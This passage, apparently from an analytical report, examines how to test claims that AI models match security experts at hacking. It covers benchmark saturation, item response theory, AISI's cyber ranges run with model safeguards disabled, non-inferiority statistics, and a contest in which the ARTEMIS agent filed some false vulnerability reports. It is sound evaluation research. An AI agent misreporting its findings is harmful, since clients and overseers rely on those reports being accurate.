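This may partly explain some rapid reversals. Margondai and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. When the test appeared in 2025, at least one person had solved essentially every puzzle, while the leading models scored under 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 95% in September 2026. Models surely became much better at such puzzles, but the puzzles were initially an unusually unfavourable sample of tasks for them.

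The ExploitGym tasks on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, show the second kind of selection because some come from a collection of flaws for which people had already submitted working exploits. People have solved all of those tasks, but that doesn't make the human baseline 100%. Each exploit shows only that somebody succeeded once, perhaps after weeks of work, and the same person might fail on most of the other tasks.

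The choice of tasks can also put people at a disadvantage. In a medical study that Margondai and colleagues discuss, an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published cases, compared with an average of 20% for 21 physicians. The cases had been chosen for being extremely difficult to diagnose, and the physicians were generalists who weren't allowed to search for information or consult colleagues. We can therefore learn little from this result about how the system would compare with specialists on ordinary patients.

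It is better to choose tasks by a rule that doesn't depend on who has solved them. For example, testers could include every serious V8 flaw that becomes public in a given three-month period, or a random sample of the jobs a security company took on last year. Some tasks may turn out to be impossible, but they will be impossible for both the experts and the model.

### Would a broader set of tasks solve the problem?

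A developer might reply that a broad enough test avoids all these problems. With hundreds of tasks from every part of security, no single task would affect the result much, and a model that did better than experts in every area would be ahead however the areas were weighted.

A larger and more varied test reduces the effect of luck and of a few badly chosen tasks. But the number of tasks can be a poor guide to their variety. SRE-Bench, another test that OpenAI used, has 262 reverse-engineering tasks made from only 19 programs. A model that can analyze one of those programs will probably do well on several tasks.

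A broad test can also leave out the same things as a narrow one. FrontierCyber covers phones, databases and browsers, but in every challenge Irregular chooses the target and the goal, and a hidden piece of data confirms success. Irregular has said it could add challenges in which the model must avoid triggering alarms. Adding more challenges of the existing kind will make the score more precise but not more representative. If a test leaves out 30% of a job, a model with a perfect score may be able to do anywhere from 70% to 100% of the job.

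Testing each skill separately also doesn't show whether a model can do a whole job. GPT-6 Astra had perfect averages in two of the three areas of Irregular's atomic challenges, but averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, which required it to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Some of the difference may be due to evasion or harder individual steps. But a long attack also requires the model to recover from mistakes and change its plan, and short tasks barely test these abilities.

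Tests could cover some of the missing work if people did the scoring. Testers could give experts and a model two weeks with the same twenty programs, let them decide where to look, and ask the programs' maintainers to judge the reports without knowing who wrote them. This would test how well the experts and the model choose targets and recognise which flaws matter. It would be slow and expensive, and the maintainers might disagree, but a test that leaves out such work can't support a claim about the whole profession.

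The easier solution is to make a narrower claim. UK AISI, for example, limits its estimates of how long a task models can handle to tasks "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". A developer could likewise claim only that a model matches experts at writing exploits for newly published V8 flaws. There are few enough of these flaws that testers could include nearly all those from a given period, with little need for sampling.

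## What does a perfect or near-perfect score show?

Even a well-chosen set of tasks stops being useful for comparing a model with experts once the model solves nearly all of them. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong performers. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the ability the test demands, but not how much more it has or how it compares with people who would also get full marks.

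A full score is stronger evidence that a model matches top experts when fewer experts would get one. Suppose 200 penetration testers take a test and 20 of them solve every task. If a model also solves every task, its developer can truthfully say that no expert beat it. But the model may be better or worse than all 20 of those testers, and only harder tasks could show which. If just one of the 200 had solved every task, the same score would be much stronger evidence that the model is close to the best.

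Claude Mythos Preview got full marks on 35 Cybench challenges, but there is no figure for the share of professionals who could do the same. Cybench records how long the first successful team took on each challenge in the original competition, with times ranging from two minutes to almost 25 hours. So each challenge has been solved by at least one human team, but Cybench has no results for a group of professionals who attempted all 35. With enough time, perhaps one professional in five could solve them all, or perhaps one in a thousand. The same figure is missing for newer results, such as the 100% on ExploitBench that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

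### Placing people and tasks on one scale

Item response theory, which specialists in educational testing use to design examinations, explains exactly what a full score leaves out. In its simplest form, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, every person has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty *b*, and

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − θ))

Someone whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 95% if it is three units higher. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so people, models and tasks can share a scale. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the time a human takes as the difficulty.

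Testers estimate a person's ability, θ, by finding the value that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. Someone who usually solves tasks below difficulty 1 and usually fails those above it probably has an ability of about 1. But if someone solves everything, a higher ability always fits the results better, so the estimate rises without limit. The table below shows this for a test of five tasks with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

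| Ability | Chance of full marks | Chance of solving a new task of difficulty 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 1% |
| 4 | 82% | 5% |
| 6 | 97% | 27% |
| 10 | over 99% | 95% |

People with abilities of 4 and 10 will probably both get full marks, but on the harder task the person with an ability of 4 will nearly always fail and the other will nearly always succeed. Full marks don't set an upper limit on a person's ability, but testers can still calculate a lower limit. Anyone with an ability below about 0.7 would get full marks less than 5% of the time, so a person who gets them is probably above that.

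Some statistical programs avoid an infinite ability estimate for a perfect score by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve. The distance between the resulting estimate and the hardest task depends largely on that assumption. If a developer used such an estimate to say how far a model is ahead of experts, the size of the lead would mostly reflect the statistician's choice of assumption.

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks until everyone fails some of them. The theory also assumes that a task harder for one test-taker is harder for all. GPT-6 Astra's uneven results on Irregular's Medium and Hard challenges suggest that people and models may not find the same tasks harder. Testers should therefore estimate task difficulty separately for people and for models, and use a single scale only if the two sets of estimates roughly agree.

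Testers can also make an old test harder by limiting what the model may use, as AISI did when it capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task. Or they can measure something other than success, such as the number of actions used, which can differ between players who finish the same level. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, where a score for solving levels would have left little to compare. According to OpenAI's announcement, the model also used actions more efficiently than a human baseline on 96% of the levels.

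### How AISI's hacking tests ran out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023 and has had to replace its tests several times. It first questioned models in chat, then used capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), and later used cyber ranges. By spring 2026 it had 95 CTFs at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder reports that every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February. At the next level, for practitioners, GPT-5.5 succeeded 99% of the time.

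The expert tasks remained difficult for longer. No model could complete any of them before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In AISI's next report, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The Decoder notes that the gap between the two models is within the margin of error, but doesn't explain why Mythos Preview's score changed.

The change probably amounts to about five runs. In April, AISI ran each of these tasks five times. The later scores, including 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, would all fit a set of 21 expert tasks, or 105 runs per model. If that guess is right, 73% means 77 successes and 68.6% means 72. AISI may have corrected the grading, replaced some tasks or run the model again. If it repeated all 105 runs, each with an independent 70% chance of success, luck alone would change the total by five or more about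 half the time. Comparing scores from different reports is still risky. April's 73% is higher than GPT-5.5's 71.4%, but GPT-5.5 scored higher when AISI reported the two models together.

The cyber ranges were harder. On The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, while the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested succeeded in three. The newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten. Neither model could at first complete Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, because both got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial controls. Their scores of zero are therefore little evidence of how well they can attack industrial systems, just as a full score is little evidence of ability beyond the test.

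The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* says the newer version cleared both ranges, since it also solved Cooling Tower. Clearing a range once does not saturate it, because a model that succeeds 60% of the time leaves plenty of room for a better model to score higher. But the AI Security Institute had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the strongest models from one another.

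The tasks that UK AISI used to estimate time horizons reached their limit at about the same time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, but their scores were near-perfect, so the tasks couldn't be used to measure the new rate. AISI couldn't say whether the two models marked the start of a new trend.

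### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published the results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The model is told to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and receives no other instructions.

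AISI deliberately left a weak route through its earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route. To succeed, a model therefore has to find an unintended weakness.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
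| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol under these conditions, though AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt. The task was too easy to separate the two Astra models by success rate, but the newer one typically took 64% less time and cost 61% less.

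Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is evidence that the range demanded more than familiar techniques. But skilled human attackers also work this way, and we can't judge from AISI's description whether they would do it better than the models.

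The result has many caveats. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) adds that AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had automatic protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked the latest updates. AISI also had to turn off a built-in Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

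These caveats limit what we can infer about attacks on real companies. They would matter much less in a comparison with people, because a human team attacking the same range would have the same head start and also face no defenders. Even if the range had no flaws, we would still need that team's results to claim that the model matches experts.

Thesis9 also reports that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't measure how much harder. To place the two ranges on one scale, it would need models or people who succeed some of the time on both, but the three models it tested on Zero Energy either always failed or always succeeded.

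### Five months of building and five hours of solving

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Thesis9 points out that comparing these times compares building the test with passing it. Some news coverage made this comparison, implying that the model had done in five hours what took people five months. Someone may spend a day writing a crossword that a good solver finishes in ten minutes, but that doesn't make the solver a hundred times better at crosswords, because writing and solving them are different tasks.

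Building a secure network is also a different problem from attacking one. Builders have to close every route, install machines, get software to work together and wait for reviews, while an attacker needs only one route. The five months spent building Zero Energy therefore don't show whether a strong human team would have solved it in an afternoon or failed after a month.

The five-hour time is also the fastest of twelve runs. The median of 15.4 hours better reflects how long the model usually takes, but even the median can't support a claim about relative speed without a human time to compare it with. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, lists three models and no people in its summary of what AISI evaluated. The news accounts based on the report don't mention a human attempt either.

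The expert review of the network's design provides a little indirect evidence about people, because the models found a way through a network that these specialists had tried to make secure. But the experts reviewed a design and didn't spend days attacking the finished network, and the misconfiguration may have appeared only when AISI built it. The head of AISI wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. That is evidence that AISI underestimated the models, but it doesn't measure how well human attackers would do.

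A real baseline would require several teams of professional attackers to try the same version of Zero Energy from the same starting point. AISI could record how many succeeded and how long they took. If most of the teams also succeeded, the success rates would do little to distinguish them from the model, but AISI could still compare their times with the model's.

### What can we infer from twelve successes in twelve runs?

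A perfect record doesn't mean that the true success rate is 100%. If a model has probability *p* of solving Zero Energy in one run, and the runs are independent, its chance of solving it in all twelve is *p*¹². At a true rate of 90%, that would happen 28% of the time. To find the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians look for the value of *p* that would produce it only 5% of the time. For *n* successes in *n* runs, this gives

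> lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 78% on its success rate. A model that fails one attempt in five could therefore match this record with moderate luck. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes, the bound is 76%. It would fall to 66% if AISI counted the interrupted run as a failure, but excluding that run is reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the model.

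More runs would raise the bound, though slowly. AISI would need 29 successes without a failure to show that the true rate is above 90%, and 59 to show that it is above 95%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, 59 runs would total about $10,000, which is small compared with the cost of five months of building.

These bounds apply only to Zero Energy. Twelve runs are a good sample of what the model does on that network, but it is the only hardened network in the sample. For one success in one trial, the formula gives a lower bound of 5%. This means that if the model could take over only one in twenty such networks, there would still be a 5% chance that AISI happened to build one of those. It is much more plausible that the model could take over many similar networks, because it did original research to get through this one. But that argument rests on how the model succeeded, and even many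 more runs on the same network wouldn't strengthen it much.

The same distinction applies to Mythos Preview's Cybench score. The model succeeded in all ten trials on each of 35 challenges. Those 350 successes give a lower bound of over 99% on how reliably it solves those particular challenges. For a claim about new challenges of the same kind, the number of challenges matters more than the number of runs. With 35 challenges, the lower bound is only about 92%, and even that assumes they are a random sample of such challenges.

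### Why experts rarely get full marks

Faults in a test can also let a model score higher than any expert could. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) hired people who had a PhD or were working towards one to write the questions, then gave the questions to other experts in the same field, who scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored only 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

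After learning the correct answers, the experts recognised some of their errors as clear mistakes. Leaving those out raises their score to 74%, so they account for about a quarter of the marks lost. The other marks were lost to a mix of gaps in the experts' knowledge and questions whose official answers may be wrong or open to dispute.

Faulty questions lower the highest score that someone who knows the subject can expect. If a test has 100 questions and the official answer to five of them is wrong, an expert who answers every question correctly will score 95. A model's score of 100 would be suspicious, because the model must have chosen the wrong answer on all five, which is very unlikely by chance if each question has four options. The model may have seen the answers in its training data, or it may share the question writers' misconceptions.

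Careless mistakes lower the human score further. If the same expert misreads or miscalculates 3% of the 95 sound questions, the score falls to about 92. A model that makes no such mistakes but lacks the knowledge to answer 2% of the sound questions will score about 93. It will appear to beat the expert, even though the expert knows the answers to all 95.

Whether slips should count depends on the claim. An employer who relies on one person's unchecked answers will suffer from that person's slips, so the lower figure is relevant. For a claim about the most that experts can do, 74% is the better baseline, since experts usually have time and colleagues to check important work. But the 74% relies on people's own judgment after they have seen the right answer, and they may convince themselves that they knew it. The adjustment also corrects for slips but not for lucky guesses, and someone who guesses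 among four options will be right a quarter of the time. A model compared with the adjusted figure should get the same chance to review and correct its errors.

Security tasks can be faulty too. A capture-the-flag server may crash, or the grader may reject a correct answer, as happened when Anthropic scored Cybench. Testers could show each expert the intended solutions to the tasks that expert failed, and ask whether each task was sound and whether the failure was a slip. Testers should then remove the faulty tasks from everyone's score, including those the model solved.

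## What statistical result would show that a model matches experts?

After removing the faulty tasks, testers still have to decide whether the scores are close enough to count as a match. Suppose they draw 40 hacking tasks at random for a model and another 40 of the same kind for a group of experts. The model solves 30 (75%) and the experts solve 32 (80%), so the model is 5 points behind. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −23 to +13 points, which includes zero, so a standard test would show no significant difference between the model and the experts.

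If a test finds no significant difference between a model and experts, that doesn't mean they are equal. A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no difference. Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that a non-significant result may come from a study that was too small. If the model's true success rate were 60% and the experts' were 80%, a test with 40 tasks per side would miss the difference about half the time. A smaller test would miss it even more often, so a developer could make a finding of "no significant difference from experts" more likely by using fewer tasks.

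### Non-inferiority and equivalence

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a cheaper or safer treatment with an established one. Their solution is a non-inferiority test, which starts by assuming that the new treatment is worse by at least a stated amount and looks for evidence against that. The amount is the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that would still count as matching. In the notation of the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the researchers try to show that

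> C − T < M

where C is the effect of the established treatment (the control), T is the effect of the new one and M is the margin. For a claim of expert parity, C is the experts' true score and T is the model's. Testers can conclude that the model is non-inferior if the whole 95% interval for its score minus the experts' is above −M.

One trial of this kind, CAP-IT, compared lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic with higher doses and longer courses in children with pneumonia. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) gives a margin of 8 points and a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The whole interval was within the margin, so the trial showed non-inferiority.

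An equivalence test is stricter than a non-inferiority test because the interval has to stay within the margin on both sides, so a model that was far better than the experts would fail it. Expert parity means doing at least as well as experts, so non-inferiority is usually the right test.

The table shows four possible results with a 10-point margin.

| Model | Experts | Difference in points (95% interval) | Conclusion |
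|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 32 of 40 | −5 (−23 to +13) | Inconclusive |
| 200 of 250 | 200 of 250 | 0 (−7 to +7) | Non-inferior |
| 600 of 800 | 640 of 800 | −5 (−9 to −1) | Non-inferior, but worse |
| 180 of 250 | 225 of 250 | −18 (−25 to −11) | Worse by more than the margin |

The original example doesn't show whether the model matches the experts or is worse, since it could be anywhere from 23 points worse to 13 points better. According to Axelsson, medical researchers fairly often present inconclusive results like this as support for non-inferiority. With 800 tasks per side, the same scores would show that the model is worse than the experts, but by less than 10 points. A developer with that result should say that the model is "within 10 points of experts", not that it matches them.

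To plan a test, we can estimate how many tasks it needs. If the model and the experts are truly equal, the number that gives an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority is roughly

> tasks per side = 7.85 × (model's variance + experts' variance) ÷ margin²

For tasks that are either solved or not, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. If the model and the experts both have a true success rate of 80%, each variance is 0.16, and a 10-point margin requires 7.85 × 0.32 ÷ 0.01, or about 250 independent tasks per side. With 40 tasks per side, the chance of showing non-inferiority is about 20%. A 5-point margin would require about 1,000 tasks per side. A 10-point margin would also require about 1,000 if the model were truly 5 points worse, because the test would then have to distinguish a 5-point shortfall from a 10-point one.

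These calculations use a standard approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this approximation usually makes intervals much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In the 40-task example, it gives almost the same interval as a method designed for small samples. But if both sides had solved all 40 tasks, it would have given an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty.

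### Choosing the margin

In security, how far a model can trail experts and still count as matching them depends on how much harm the shortfall would do. Suppose a bank's software has 250 serious flaws, of which experts would find 80% and a model 70%. If the bank relied on the model instead of the experts, it would miss 25 more flaws. The same 10-point gap would matter little to an attacker who can safely retry, because three independent attempts would raise a 70% success rate to 97% and an 80% rate to 99%. The acceptable margin also depends on the experts' score. If experts solve only 12% of the tasks, a model that solves 3% would count as matching them under a 10-point margin.

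Drug regulators limit the margin to the established drug's whole advantage over a placebo, which the FDA calls M1. A larger margin could let a useless drug pass, so researchers usually choose one smaller than M1, called M2, based on clinical judgement about how much of the benefit patients could acceptably lose. In security, competent testers who aren't experts could serve as the placebo. If experts beat them by only 8 points, a 10-point margin would let ordinary testers pass as experts.

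Axelsson describes a common rule that caps the margin at half the lower end of the 95% interval for the established treatment's advantage. If the 95% interval for experts' lead over ordinary testers ran from 10 to 20 points, the cap would be 5 points, so the 10-point margin in the example would be too large.

The margin can also be based on how much experts differ from one another, as in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a paper on detecting seizures in newborns. This seems fair because it doesn't hold a model to a standard that experts don't meet among themselves. A careless or mixed group of experts could produce a wide margin, but the paper reduces this risk by using the smallest of the bounds it calculates.

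The people whom a shortfall would harm should have the most say in choosing the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) recommends consulting experts in the field or patient representatives. For software flaws, that would mean the software's maintainers and the security staff of organisations that use it. A developer shouldn't choose the margin alone, since a wider one makes its claim easier to support. Even with wide consultation, people may disagree. Drug companies complained that the FDA's draft guidance defined M2 "subjectively", and Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version offered no new definition.

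The margin has to be chosen before anyone sees the results. In the 40-task example, choosing a margin of 25 points afterwards would turn an inconclusive result into a finding of parity. The European Medicines Agency also rejects the argument that a wide margin is acceptable because a trial that could support a narrower one would cost too much. Researchers should report when a trial can't answer the question.

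A developer might save money by comparing each new model with the previous one instead of testing experts again, but the shortfalls can add up. With a 10-point margin, the first model could be 9 points worse than the experts, and the next two could each be 9 points worse than the model before. All three could pass their tests, though the last would be 27 points behind the experts.

### Why a poor test favours parity

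In most studies, careless work makes it harder for researchers to find the difference they are looking for, but in a non-inferiority test it can help them succeed. Tired experts or repeated server crashes may hold back the better side and bring the scores closer together. The FDA points out that two drugs may have similar results because both worked or because neither did.

The European Medicines Agency considers a trial with three groups (the new treatment, the established one and a placebo) scientifically the best design for comparing the two treatments. An evaluation of a model could similarly include a group of competent testers who aren't experts. If their scores on the test can't be distinguished from the experts', then a model scoring close to the experts is not evidence of expertise. This check is easier in security than in medicine, where giving patients a placebo can be unethical.

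### Testing both sides on the same tasks

In the example, the model and the experts had different tasks, and one set may have been easier. Giving both the same tasks removes this source of luck. Suppose both solve 28 of the 40 tasks, the model alone solves 2, the experts alone solve 4, and neither solves 6. The totals are still 30 and 32, but the interval shrinks to about −17 to +7 percentage points.

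*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing results by task, with the model and the experts doing the same tasks, reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between their results. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that both find the same tasks hard. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the number of tasks needed falls from 250 to about 125. At 40 hours per task and $150 an hour, that saves $750,000 in experts' pay.

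The saving will be smaller if different tasks are hard for people and for models. With a correlation of 0.2, the test would still need about 200 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, found only a weak relationship between how hard the writers of one science test thought their questions were and how hard the questions were for 22 models. Testers should therefore estimate the correlation in a small pilot before relying on a large saving.

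### Tasks, people and repeated runs

The result of a parity test depends partly on chance. Other tasks might have suited the model better or worse, other experts might have scored differently, and the model might have done better or worse on another run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation due to tasks from the variation due to runs. Running the model more times on the same tasks reduces only the variation due to runs.

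Because experts vary, a test with too few of them can be too imprecise to be useful, however many tasks it has. If experts' true success rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of four randomly chosen experts is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, even if each attempts a thousand tasks. With a 10-point margin, a model could then pass only by outscoring the experts. With 16 experts, the uncertainty falls to about 6 points. A claim about a high percentile would need still more experts, since a percentile is harder to estimate than an average.

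The relevant kinds of variation also depend on the claim. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Luck in the choice of tasks matters if a developer claims that the model matches experts on hacking tasks of this kind, but not if the claim covers only these 40 tasks.

A common mistake is to count repeated runs of one task as separate evidence. Suppose the testers run the model 20 times on each of its 40 tasks and have 20 experts try each of the experts' 40 tasks. The totals could be 600 of 800 for the model and 640 of 800 for the experts, as in the third row of the earlier table. If the testers treated all these results as independent, they would get the same interval as in that row, −9 to −1, and declare the model non-inferior. But if every attempt at a given task had the same outcome, the extra attempts would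 add no information, and the correct interval would still be −23 to +13.

The error can be calculated with a formula known as the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish:

> design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of attempts at each task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With 20 attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 800 results give about as much information as 76 independent ones. The interval is then about −18 to +8, which is inconclusive.

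Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after adjusting for groups of questions about the same passage. If a model attempts each task several times, the confidence interval should be calculated from its average result on each task. Repeated runs still make the model's score more precise. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, four runs per task halve the variance of the score compared with one run, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

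Similar problems arise when several people grade the same work. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports that an AI system scored higher than a human in 107 of 115 comparisons. Each comparison uses one rater's scores for one case, and four raters scored 26 to 31 cases each. The paper's supplementary test treats different raters' scores for the same case as independent, so its p-value of less than 10⁻²⁰ is too small. A correct test would almost certainly still favour the AI system because its lead is so large, but the same mistake could change the conclusion if the result were closer.

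### The average expert and the best expert

Even a precise statistical result may measure something other than what the reader wants to know. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for three experts and a model.

| Task | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Experts' average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser exploit | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Network attack | 30 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 55 |
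| Reverse engineering | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| *Average* | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The model's average score equals that of every expert, but on each task at least one expert beats it. Comparing the averages tests whether the model matches a typical expert across all the tasks. Comparing the model with the best expert on each task tests whether it could match a team that gives each task to the right specialist. On these scores, the model would match a typical expert but not such a team. Neither comparison tests whether the model could replace an expert in a job or have the same effect in the world.

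If testers choose the best expert by score after the test, they will often choose someone who was lucky. It is fairer to name the specialist for each area beforehand and give that person and the model several new tasks in the area. To support a claim that it matches the best expert in every area, the model must pass every area's test. If it truly equals the specialists in three areas, and each test independently has an 80% chance of showing that it does, it will pass all three only about half the time.

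### What to register beforehand

Testers can preregister their plan, meaning they publish it before collecting any data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows why this matters when experiments are easy to repeat. In a simulation, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

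Developers can choose a favourable version even more easily in a parity test, because they can rerun a model cheaply but may be able to afford only one test of the experts. Suppose the non-inferiority margin is 10 points and a model is truly 10 points worse than the experts. One test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing non-inferiority. If the developer tries 20 prompts, each in an independent test, the chance that at least one wrongly shows it is about 40%. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to register the exact model version and prompts, and to disclose how many alternatives they tried in pilot tests.

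A registered plan for a test of finding software flaws might include these entries:

| What to register | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Researchers with at least three confirmed memory-safety flaws in the past two years |
| Level | The average of those who scored in the top fifth on a separate qualifying test |
| Tasks | 200 serious flaws, drawn at random from those made public after the model's training cutoff |
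| Budgets | $3,000 per flaw for each side; experts use their own tools but no AI |
| Margin | 10 points, agreed with maintainers of the affected software |
| Analysis | Paired by flaw, with the model's runs averaged and an allowance for differences among experts; refusals and unfinished attempts count as failures |

Paying 40 experts to attempt five flaws each will cost $600,000. The plan includes 200 tasks, more than the 125 calculated above, because one expert's five results are not fully independent.

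*PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) recommends submitting the plan to a repository that records the date, then explaining any departures from it in the final report. Testers can also register what they will say after each possible result. For an inconclusive result, they might write, "This test could not establish whether the model is within 10 points of the experts."

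## What have direct contests between models and security professionals found?

The contests held so far fall well short of such a plan. Few involved top experts, and most organisers wanted to run a good competition, not to test a claim of parity. But the contests gave people and AI agents the same targets, which few evaluations of hacking ability do. The best-documented ones took place in 2025, with models that are now far behind the best.

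### Ten professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a large research university's computer science network, with the university's permission. The network was in active use and had about 8,000 machines. Each participant got a student's account and a computer with standard hacking tools, and had to find and report as many flaws as possible.

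The researchers recruited people by word of mouth and through security communities and professional organisations, then chose ten using a questionnaire. Seven of the ten had found at least one publicly listed vulnerability, and four of those had found critical ones in programs with at least 500,000 users. The participants rated their own overall hacking skill between 6 and 8 on a scale where 10 meant "global expert". They were competent professionals, and some were very good, but none claimed to be among the best in the world. Each received $2,000 for at least ten hours' work, with no bonus for doing well.

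The main AI entrant was ARTEMIS, a scaffold that the researchers built for the study. A supervising model divides up the work and other models carry it out. ARTEMIS then tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. The table shows some of the 15 places in the ranking.

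| Place | Contestant | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 13 | Professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but its second place depends on the scoring rule. Each valid flaw earned points for severity, from 1 for a minor remark to 8 for a critical flaw, and more points for technical difficulty. The study deducted nothing for invalid reports. If it had deducted three points for each, the same number a medium-severity flaw earned, ARTEMIS would have dropped to third. The ranking also seems to contain an error. Applying the study's weights to its own list of findings gives the fourth-place professional 93.8 points instead of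 85.8, only 1.4 behind ARTEMIS.

Of the professionals' 71 reports, one was false and one was a duplicate. The mixed version of ARTEMIS made two false reports out of 11, while the GPT-5 version made four false reports and one duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the website had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed the mistake at once. False reports would matter more to a client who has to check every report than they did in the ranking.

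The professionals and ARTEMIS each missed flaws that the other found. Eight of the ten professionals gained control of Windows machines through a remote-access tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which worked from the command line, reported some minor problems with the same tool and moved on. But the command line also helped ARTEMIS. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page, while the people who tried gave up when the page wouldn't open.

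Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. This suggests its main difficulty was noticing where a flaw might be, rather than exploiting it.

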